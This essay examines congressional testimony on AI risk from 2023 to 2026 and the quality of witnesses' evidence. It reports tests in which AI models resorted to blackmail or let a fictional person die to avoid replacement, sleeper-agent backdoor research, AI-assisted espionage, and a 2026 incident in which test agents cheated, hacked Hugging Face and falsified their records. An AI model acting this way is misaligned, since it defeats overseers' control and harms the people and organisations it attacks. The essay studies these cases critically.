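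Some witnesses presented both kinds of evidence together. In his testimony on beating China, Schmidt warned that AI might help people modify pathogens or find unknown security holes, and he called for talks with China about bioterrorism. In one paragraph of *Testimony of David M. Turk* (2025), Turk said he wanted the country to win the race and to confront AI's risks "head-on". But urgency about China could change what witnesses used a warning to support. Schmidt told the committee that AI smarter than people might come within a decade and that "We need to get there first", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025). Bengio had given senators a similar forecast in 2023 as a reason for stricter control.

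Party control explains part of the change, though more so in the Senate than in the House, which Republicans had controlled since 2023. Mace's hearing in March 2024 had already concentrated on regulation and China, so the House hearings of 2025 partly continued that focus.

Committee jurisdiction also affected which evidence came up. An energy committee will naturally ask about power plants, and the Senate hearings with the most safety evidence had been before the Judiciary Committee. But jurisdiction alone does not explain the Senate Commerce hearing, because that committee also oversees NIST, which tests AI models, and Cruz could have invited a witness to discuss those tests.

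DeepSeek's release clearly prompted the hearing of 8 April and gave other witnesses a new example, but Matheny and Mace had both raised concerns about China before the release. Many witnesses from May onwards talked about state laws because of the moratorium, but the April hearings on energy had other origins.

In the Senate, the party in charge, the committee and the political agenda all changed within a few months, so the records are not enough to tell their effects apart. Catastrophic risk was no longer the main subject at a major Senate hearing that spring. It came up again within weeks in the House, where the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party heard from a co-founder of Anthropic on 25 June.

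## June to December 2025: company disclosures return as evidence

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened its 25 June 2025 hearing by describing a new Cold War with AI at its center. The committee still spent more time on AI escaping human control than senators had in May, partly because Anthropic had just published tests in which its own model behaved badly. The hearing transcript is *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

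The witnesses were Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped start the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

### What the witnesses said about losing control

Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races: the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage, and another toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he described as "humanity against time". He said such systems, in the wrong hands and without guardrails, could destroy electric grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world.

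Beall cited no test for any of this. He relied on warnings from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, and on the conduct of AI's developers, who he said were "purchasing remote bunkers". He credited that detail to Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, who had just shown a poster about OpenAI's chief scientist reportedly wanting to build a bunker before releasing human-level AI. Beall's version changed one man's reported wish into purchases by several people.

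Beall's recommendations were more careful. He said members urgently needed data, and he asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted narrow talks with China about limits each side could verify. He later said the danger starts when AI can build its own successors.

Mahnken stressed that little could be predicted. He worried less about AI getting out of control than about Chinese commanders trusting it too much and starting a war because a program's output had convinced them they could win. He also feared that Americans would slow down by taking "counsel of our fears". When Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, Mahnken said "Absolutely", and added that he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks.

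He offered this only as a suspicion, and there was public evidence against it. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, coauthored the 2023 paper on extreme AI risks that Yoshua Bengio led. Their participation doesn't establish what the Chinese government thinks, but it shows that some conversation was going on.

Clark said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "We have to get safety right." He expected AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" to be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. The phrase has no test, so it is hard to say even now whether his date was right.

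### The blackmail test

Clark was the only witness to describe an experiment on loss of control. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave it emails implying that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another AI system. Clark said that in some scenarios Claude threatened to reveal the affair to preserve itself. He said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, and that nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

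He gave no rates, although Anthropic had published them. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported blackmail in 84% of runs of one version of the scenario, in which the replacement model shared Claude's values. *Agentic Misalignment*, a report Anthropic published five days before the hearing, gave rates of 96% for Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for China's DeepSeek-R1.

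These percentages are high because Anthropic built the scenario to produce the behavior. It gave the model a compromising secret, threatened it with replacement, and left it few options besides blackmail. When the testers gave Claude Opus 4 more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as pleading with the people in charge. The 96% rate in this one contrived scenario therefore does not measure how likely an office assistant is to blackmail its user.

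The result still has some value despite the artificial setting. In one variation, Anthropic had Claude first consider whether the situation was a test. Claude attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. If those statements reflected Claude's actual assessment, obviously artificial tests may make a model look safer than it is.

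At the hearing, four descriptions of these experiments pulled in different directions.

| Speaker | Description at the hearing | Anthropic's published account |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, opening statement | Claude attempted blackmail "in some scenarios" | 84% or 96% of runs in the main versions |
| Krishnamoorthi | An AI named Alex let a human named Kyle die to save itself | Most models tested did this in a separate, more extreme scenario; Kyle was fictional |
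| Neal Dunn, a Republican | "ChatGPT 4, Claude" tried to blackmail its chief engineer despite clear instructions | The May test involved Claude and a fictional engineer |
| Clark, later | An AI that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" | No rate for ordinary use |

Krishnamoorthi's version was the most alarming. He said that Anthropic had "created an AI named Alex", but Alex was a role the testers gave to models from several companies. He asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to "essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that Anthropic put its models in extreme situations and published how the models behaved. When Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, Clark said "Correct." Krishnamoorthi had called it an experiment, but a listener could have missed that nobody had been in danger.

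Dunn also stressed that he was describing an experiment, and he sensibly noted that Claude had used the damaging information without checking whether it was true. His mention of ChatGPT and ignored instructions may have come from a different test, in which Palisade Research found that an OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged its own shutdown.

Dunn then asked whether he should worry about his computer turning on him. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it. That was a good reason to expect Dunn would hear about such problems, but publishing a result does not fix the model.

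Clark used the phrase "very occasionally" when Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked him about AI that does its own research. Clark said nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its successor. His point is good, but "occasionally" is wrong both for the tests, where blackmail was usual, and for ordinary use, where he had said it had not been seen.

### How the risk evidence became an argument about China

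After describing the blackmail test, Clark said, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The results did little to support that comparison, since DeepSeek-R1 had attempted blackmail less often than Claude. He may have meant that American officials could inspect and influence American companies. That is true, but the experiment did not test it.

Clark also said that Chinese models had the same potential for misuse as American ones without the same protections. He first told the committee that the main intervention Anthropic could see in systems like DeepSeek's was to make them conform to Communist Party doctrine. When Krishnamoorthi questioned him, he made the much stronger claim that DeepSeek did no safety work beyond that. Krishnamoorthi presented two screenshots of responses to his staff's request for a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude had refused and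 DeepSeek had complied. This evidence has the same weakness as the chatbot exhibits that senators brought in 2023, because it shows only how the models differed on one request.

Dunn asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that seem normal until a trigger phrase changes their behavior. He said an Anthropic team would need about a month to check a model for this. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Clark was right to call the threat "potential". Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained the triggers into their own models, which showed that the hazard was possible and hard to detect, but not that any Chinese developer had built such a model.

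All of this supported his first recommendation, tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic would benefit from those controls because it competes with Chinese developers. He also wanted the federal government to be able to test models, including for behavior like the blackmail, and the experiment supports this recommendation more directly.

Clark was, however, more hesitant about making such tests compulsory than Anthropic had been in 2023, when Dario Amodei told senators that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. When Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked about mandatory verification for high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early because industry and government first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. He called this an example of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". Earlier, he had told Johnson that Anthropic saw no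 tradeoff between the two.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, connected the two subjects by asking whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether this would endanger everyone regardless of what the United States did. If so, beating China would not be enough, and Beall's proposal for talks would look more urgent. Her time had run out, so she asked for the answers in writing.

### The cyber-espionage report

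Anthropic's next major disclosure, on 13 November 2025, was about a real incident rather than a test. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against companies and governments. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified about it under oath to two House Homeland Security subcommittees on 17 December. The committee published his written statement in the same file as that of Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, under the title *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (Hansen, 2025).

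According to Graham's written statement, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, and a handful of the attempts succeeded. Human operators chose the targets, reviewed Claude's results and approved the most important steps. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

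Graham included three limitations. Claude often made things up, including login details and successes that had not occurred, so the operators had to check its work. The campaign still needed people at several points, and it used no fundamentally new methods. Graham did not mention any of these limitations in his spoken opening statement, though he said that only a few attempts had succeeded. He acknowledged the lack of new methods when questioned.

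The most widely repeated figure was that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of the campaign. Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in writing, but when he spoke, according to Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, he applied it to "the work that previously required humans to do". These shares can differ. If a program does nine quick tasks and a person does one that takes all day, the program has done 90% of the tasks but much less of the work. Ordinary hacking software also already automated some tasks, so Claude may have replaced older software rather than people for part of the 80 to 90%.

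Graham also gave a "preliminary estimate" that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. He described this as uplift, but Anthropic had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same operators would have broken into with their usual tools. A skilled team might also have chosen fewer targets and succeeded more often.

### What Anthropic withheld, and what critics objected to

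Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the conversations in which the operators directed Claude. It also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruders. Graham testified that the company had shared the indicators with partners, including other AI developers. Some secrecy was reasonable, since victims may not want publicity and the conversations could have served as instructions for other attackers. Withholding the indicators from the public was harder to justify, because security companies routinely publish them.

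Several security researchers complained about this in November. Others doubted that the achievement was as large as Anthropic suggested. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said that the attackers had invented nothing new, which Anthropic accepted. The company also corrected its announcement the next day. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in total, often several per second.

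These objections weaken the claim about scale more than the claim that the campaign took place. Graham's point about invented login details also partly answers Tentler's objection, because the attackers had the same trouble with the model as other users but didn't need to succeed against most of their targets.

Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Graham cited the network the operators used to hide themselves, a list of targets that matched known Chinese interests, and a work schedule that followed Chinese lunch breaks and national holidays. The daily hours are weak evidence, since other countries share the time zone and a careful impostor could copy them, though the holidays are somewhat stronger evidence. The technical evidence was probably the strongest, but the public could not see it.

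### How members used it

Josh Brecheen, a Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, said before Graham spoke that the attack showed complex campaigns could run with "little to no human interaction". But Graham said in his own statement that humans did 10 to 20% of the tasks and that their approval was essential. Brecheen had better support for his claim that such attackers would find other ways to get the technology if American companies blocked them.

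Andy Ogles, the other Republican chairman, asked whether the incident was an early warning. Graham called it the clearest evidence so far that sophisticated state groups would use these models. Ogles then asked how competing companies could share information about threats. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, criticized President Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips, then asked whether they would help China. Graham said that with similar computing power, Chinese laboratories could train models as capable of cyberattacks as American ones. In their opening rounds, neither Ogles nor Thanedar asked how Anthropic had calculated the 80 to 90% figure or whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

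Graham had already addressed the subject of Thanedar's question in writing. He wrote that the spies had used an American model because it was the best, that it was the best because export controls had held China back, and that Anthropic could catch them only because they had used its servers. The last claim is sound, because a company can monitor its own service but could not have seen an attack run on a Chinese model in China.

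The first two steps are harder to establish from one case. The group might also have chosen Claude for convenience or to look like ordinary customers. Graham wrote that many other available models could soon support such an attack, which suggests the advantage would be brief. The campaign also showed a limit of chip controls, since the group needed only accounts to use Claude.

The other witnesses gave some support for the general trend. Hansen testified that Google had found malicious software that used language models to rewrite its own code. He wrote in his statement that adversaries were "experimenting" with such software in active operations, but said at the hearing that they were "deploying" it. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, said the techniques in Anthropic's report might not be new, but the degree of automation was a meaningful change. He was interpreting the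 report and did not claim to have examined the evidence behind it.

### Compared with the study of July 2023

Anthropic's disclosures of 2025 gave Congress more to work with than the unpublished biology study that Amodei described in July 2023.

| Disclosure | Published document | Identifiable event | Outside corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology study, 2023 | None at the hearing; a short account the next day | No | None in public; a hired firm did much of the testing |
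| Blackmail test, 2025 | System card and a detailed report, both before the hearing | No, a staged scenario | Others could rerun it, because Anthropic released its code |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Public report a month before the hearing | Yes, but with unnamed victims | None in public; authorities and partners received evidence |

The blackmail test is the easiest evidence to check but the furthest from real harm. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is the hardest to check, though it is the closest to real harm. Congress could have partly checked it without exposing anyone by asking a federal agency that had received Anthropic's evidence whether it agreed about who was responsible and how much of the campaign was automated.

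### The letters of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails for a cybersecurity test. Instead of solving the problems, the models looked for the answers, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which might have held them. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had left a test and hacked other organizations.

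Clark had said in June 2025 that dangerous behavior of this kind had not yet appeared in the real world. The 2026 incidents began inside tests and did not involve blackmail, but they included attacks on real companies that had not consented.

On 3 August 2026, Ogles, who had chaired the December hearing, and the Democrat Delia Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, House Democrats sent three letters. Stanciuc counted 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the letter to Anthropic (*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

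The letter to OpenAI asked 23 questions, which were far more demanding than any that members had asked Amodei in 2023. The signers asked for the logs, the instructions and scoring given to the models, and the number of times in the past year that a model had acted outside its authorized limits. They also asked what OpenAI still did not know.

In the third letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would "answer questions under oath". All nineteen signatories were Democrats. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. The House rule that lets them call their own witnesses applies only once the majority has scheduled a hearing.

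Sworn testimony would be subject to the perjury statute, but answers to a letter from individual members may well fall outside the law against false statements.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and Anthropic also responded. Rep. Greg Casar's office called both answers insufficient because neither company had released its logs (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Casar set a new deadline of 15 September.

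OpenAI had pointed him to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk. The investigation was better corroboration than Congress had for any earlier disclosure, and it made the incident look worse. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and some 700 joined the attack. Some falsified records of their actions, and none alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued.

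In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) objected that OpenAI had given the investigators only six days of supervised access and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. A letter to OpenAI that the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published on 9 September made a similar complaint but described the data as covering a single week. One of the two letters may have confused the length of the visit with the length of the period examined.

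Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry the same day, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). As a majority subcommittee chairman, he could call a hearing, which Casar could not, and he held one on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

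The senators instead heard from METR's president, Chris Painter, who said that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating and that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this effort. They could question someone outside the company who had examined the evidence, which senators could not do in July 2023. But Painter could not explain OpenAI's decisions, such as why it let the tests continue after the warnings.

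The discussion also returned to China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet and social media so tightly would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. He also argued from general knowledge, but he challenged an assumption that had gone mostly unquestioned at the June 2025 hearing.

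In the House, Johnson gave no sign of granting the Democrats' request. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that he told CNN he favored a "partnership" with AI companies. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority and could call the witnesses themselves.

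## Who testified and what sources they cited, counted across 2023 to 2025

Senator Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee heard 21 witnesses at its six AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, and more than half had worked for a technology company or had some other tie to the industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied all 15 hours of that testimony and concluded that the industry had dominated the hearings and shaped senators' ideas about what AI would do and how to govern it.

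### How Leach reached her finding

Leach listed each witness's employer and the interest that person represented, then used thematic analysis to group passages of the testimony by theme. She found that industry witnesses and senators often shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are advancing the nation's values against foreign rivals. She argues that these beliefs made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic and drew attention away from existing harms such as scams and pollution.

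In one of her examples, Sam Altman said in May 2023 that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out that qualification. He shortened the witnesses' forecasts of danger in much the same way, so senators were careless with both warnings and promises.

The industry's share of witnesses depends on who counts as industry. Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", but her appendix lists 21 people. She labels eight of them (38%) simply as technology industry. Adding Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell, whom she places partly in the industry, brings the total to 11 (52%). Adding two people she labels as formerly in the industry brings it to 13 (62%). These five additions include some of the companies' sharper critics, so the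 total of 13 is a poor measure of how many witnesses spoke for the companies.

The mix of witnesses also varied with the subject. Technology companies supplied five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings and three of the four at the hearing on election deepfakes, but none of the four at the hearing on journalism. Their presence was strong, but Leach's word "overwhelmingly" overstates it.

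Her reading of the themes is harder to check. She reports no second coder, so it's unclear whether another reader would have marked the same passages. She also doesn't report how many passages fell under each theme or contradicted it. She looked for framings that fit theories of how powerful groups shape what other people believe they want. That is a reasonable way to find such framings, but it can't establish how common they were.

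Some testimony contradicted them. Altman proposed licenses for powerful models, and Bengio suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large models. In his written statement, Russell strongly disagreed with people who thought AI was impossible to regulate. He noted that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches were all regulated, and that food safety experts had assured him sandwiches had far more rules than AI.

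The order of events also weakens the claim that senators picked up these ideas from industry witnesses. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying the AI genie was out of the bottle, then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke in May 2023 and Dally in September. Booker may have heard the idea from companies elsewhere or just used a common expression.

Because Leach worked from the hearings themselves, she also missed some explanations in the written statements. She points out that Stuart Russell told senators human-level AI might be worth $14 quadrillion without explaining the figure, but he did explain it in writing. He imagined, but did not forecast, AI raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which he took to mean a roughly tenfold increase in world output. Output was then about $100 trillion a year, so the increase would add about $900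 trillion annually. If it began at once and lasted forever, it would be worth $14 quadrillion today at a discount rate of a little over 6%, though Russell gave neither a rate nor a starting date.

### Why committees needed company staff

It made sense to invite people from AI companies because they knew things nobody else did. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) includes an open letter from current and former employees of these companies. In it, the employees said that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were, and that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with anyone else.

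A panel without insiders would therefore have known less about the newest models, but the same secrecy makes insiders hard to contradict. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) proposed licensed outside auditors who could see confidential material and check whether a company was telling the truth. Without them, she wrote, lawmakers had to rely on companies' own accounts. Her proposal addresses the problem better than inviting fewer company witnesses would, because a professor without access to a company's files cannot check its claims either.

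### Counting the sources

A witness's affiliation shows what interest they may have, but not what evidence they offered. One rough way to compare the evidence is to count the sources in written testimony. The table below covers nine witnesses and follows these rules:

- Each source counts once per witness, however often the witness cites it. A footnote with three works counts as three, and a footnote with only a comment counts as none.
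- Reading lists and attached documents do not count, because they do not support a particular sentence. This leaves out ten articles listed by Adam Thierer, six further items listed by Mitchell and the letter attached by Saunders.
- The category depends on where the witness sent the reader. A research paper on a company's website is a company document, and a paper cited from arXiv is a preprint even if a journal published it later.
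- "Reviewed" covers academic journals and conferences. "Government" includes legislators and international bodies, and "think tank" includes advocacy groups and foundations. "Other" covers books, blogs, videos, social media posts, open letters and university web pages.
- A self-citation is a work that the witness helped write, or that came from the company or research institute where the witness worked. A university as a whole does not count as an institute. Self-citations also appear in one of the other columns.

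Amodei's statement contains ten links, one of them a repeat, so he cited nine sources. Six are pages on Anthropic's website, five about its research and one in support of more funding for NIST. The other three are a public statement on the risk of extinction, a letter supporting a national AI research program, and Jason Matheny's testimony from March 2023. The passage on biology links only to Matheny's unsourced warning. Amodei gives no link for his figures on the growth of computing power.

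Classifying the sources in Bengio's statement takes more judgment. The statement contains 34 links, eight of which are repeats, leaving 26 sources. Seven are on arXiv, and two are in peer-reviewed venues, one a journal and the other a conference. Five are in news outlets or magazines, three are government pages, one is from a think tank and one is OpenAI's documentation. The remaining seven include a video, a book, his own blog and a paper on international governance posted on his university web page. A second coder might reasonably count that paper as a preprint, which would raise the number of preprints to eight.

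Recounting both statements gives the same totals as the first count, nine and 26.

*Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (Inglesby, 2023) has 22 footnotes but cites only 17 sources, because many of the notes cite the same executive order or news report. Russell's 44 notes cite 48 sources. The count for Turner Lee covers only the first 23 of 50 footnotes, and those 23 cite 23 sources.

| Witness | Total | Reviewed | Preprint | Company | Government | Think tank | News | Other | Self-citations |
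|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Bengio, 2023 | 26 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Russell, 2023 | 48 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 15 | 6 |
| Inglesby, 2023 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Toner, 2024 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Saunders, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitchell, 2024 | 26 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
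| Thierer, 2025 | 37 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 14 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Turner Lee, 2025 (first 23 notes) | 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The totals add up to 202, but this counts some works more than once because several witnesses cited them. For example, Bengio and Russell both cited the MIT classroom exercise.

### Little of the reviewed work concerned catastrophe

Only 21 of the 202 citations, about 10%, are to reviewed work, and Russell made 11 of those. Even fewer were used to support the warnings about catastrophe. Russell's 11 include a 1913 paper on letter patterns in a Russian poem and a 1959 paper on a checkers program, which he used to explain the history of AI. When he described how people might lose control of AI, he cited two books by other authors, a book of his own and a preprint he cowrote.

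Inglesby cited one journal article, on synthetic biology and personalized medicine, to support a sentence about how biotechnology might save lives. None of his reviewed sources supports his warning that AI might help someone create a pandemic virus. The only journal article in the notes counted for Turner Lee is about bias in medical data.

Perhaps four of the 21 citations support a claim about catastrophic risk. Bengio and Russell cited the same article on software that proposes toxic molecules. Bengio also linked to a 2017 conference paper when discussing machines that resist being turned off. Toner quoted a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. Bengio had cited that article as a preprint in his December 2023 statement, so it went from preprint to journal article within a year without a new experiment.

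Witnesses cited few reviewed sources at least partly because there was little settled research to cite. Toner told the subcommittee that the science of measuring AI's progress and risks was "extremely immature", and that there was no neutral way to decide between experts who disagreed. The low count is a good reason to doubt precise forecasts, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

### When self-citation is a problem

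Of the 202 citations, 44 (about 22%) are self-citations. Amodei has the highest share at 67%, followed by Mitchell at 62%, Thierer at 27% and Toner at 19%.

A high share of citations to a witness's own work or employer can be reasonable. Amodei mostly linked to Anthropic's website to describe what Anthropic had done, and the company is the obvious source for that. The label "company document" also covers some pages that present research papers outsiders could examine. Mitchell cited her own paper on model cards because she had helped invent them. For her more general complaint that developers neglect data, she cited a reviewed paper by other researchers.

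Self-citation can help a reader find opposing arguments. Bengio linked to a Q&A on his blog and told senators that it included arguments for being less worried. His statement gives those arguments little space, so a skeptical staff member would have found the blog more useful than several of the independent sources.

Citing one's own work is weakest when the witness is making a disputed factual claim. For example, Thierer's note on why American technology companies succeeded leads only to more of his own commentary. A good test is whether the cited work contains new evidence.

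A count of self-citations also misses other forms of dependence. Inglesby has no self-citations, but the table lists the Reuters report of Amodei's testimony among his news sources, even though that report is not independent of Anthropic.

### What the counts miss

Witnesses often cited no source for their most important claims. Toner linked to 16 sources but gave none for the forecast of one to three years that Blumenthal repeated. Inglesby gave none for the early studies that worried him. Russell mentioned Stanford research that found that every major language model fell short of European requirements for high-stakes uses, but he did not cite it.

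The table also doesn't distinguish between claims that had no public source and claims whose source the witness left out. Saunders cited nothing for his claim that engineers could have stolen OpenAI's models, but there may have been no public document to cite. He also cited nothing for his claim about o1 and biological threats, though he could easily have linked to the system card.

A count of written sources also leaves out what witnesses said aloud, such as Bengio's estimate of how far regulation could cut the risk of a rogue AI. It also excludes material from members, such as the newspaper article Josh Hawley added to the Senate Judiciary Committee's volume for July 2023.

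Some links don't support the sentence they are attached to. In the table, Bengio's mismatched link about ChatGPT and malware counts as much as his link to the chemistry experiments, which did support his claim. Finding such errors requires opening each source and comparing it with the claim. This takes far longer than counting, but it is a much better way to judge whether a witness was reliable.

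The totals are a poor way to rank witnesses, because one good controlled trial is better evidence than 30 opinion articles. Thierer cited four times as many sources as Amodei, but that does not show which of them was right about AI.

### How far the results reach

These nine people were all prominent in the debate over AI risk or its regulation, and six testified at just two hearings (July 2023 and September 2024), so they are not a random sample. Only two of the nine testified in 2025, and neither worked for an AI company. The table omits Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave some of the most striking company evidence that year. It therefore can't show whether witnesses' sourcing improved between 2023 and 2025, or whether company executives generally cite less research than professors.

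Saunders filed testimony on catastrophic risk without citing any sources. Among the nine witnesses, poor sourcing appeared on both sides of the debate. Three cited no reviewed work, including a company executive who warned of danger and a policy analyst who opposed regulation.

Researchers could use CoCoHD, the large public set of hearing transcripts, to list hearings that mention AI and then choose witnesses at random. About 100 witnesses would be enough to estimate the share who cited reviewed work to within roughly 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Researchers would need somewhat more witnesses if they sampled whole hearings, because witnesses on the same panel tend to be similar. C-QUERI, another public collection, could help them find older hearings on other technologies for comparison.

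Software alone would not be enough. Plain-text transcripts may lose links attached to phrases, and all 26 of Bengio's sources were links of that kind. Researchers would have to collect the original statements from committee websites, especially for recent hearings whose official transcripts are not yet out. Two people should then sort the sources separately and report how often they agreed, a figure missing from both Leach's study and the table above. They should also open a random sample of the sources and record whether each supports the sentence that cites it.
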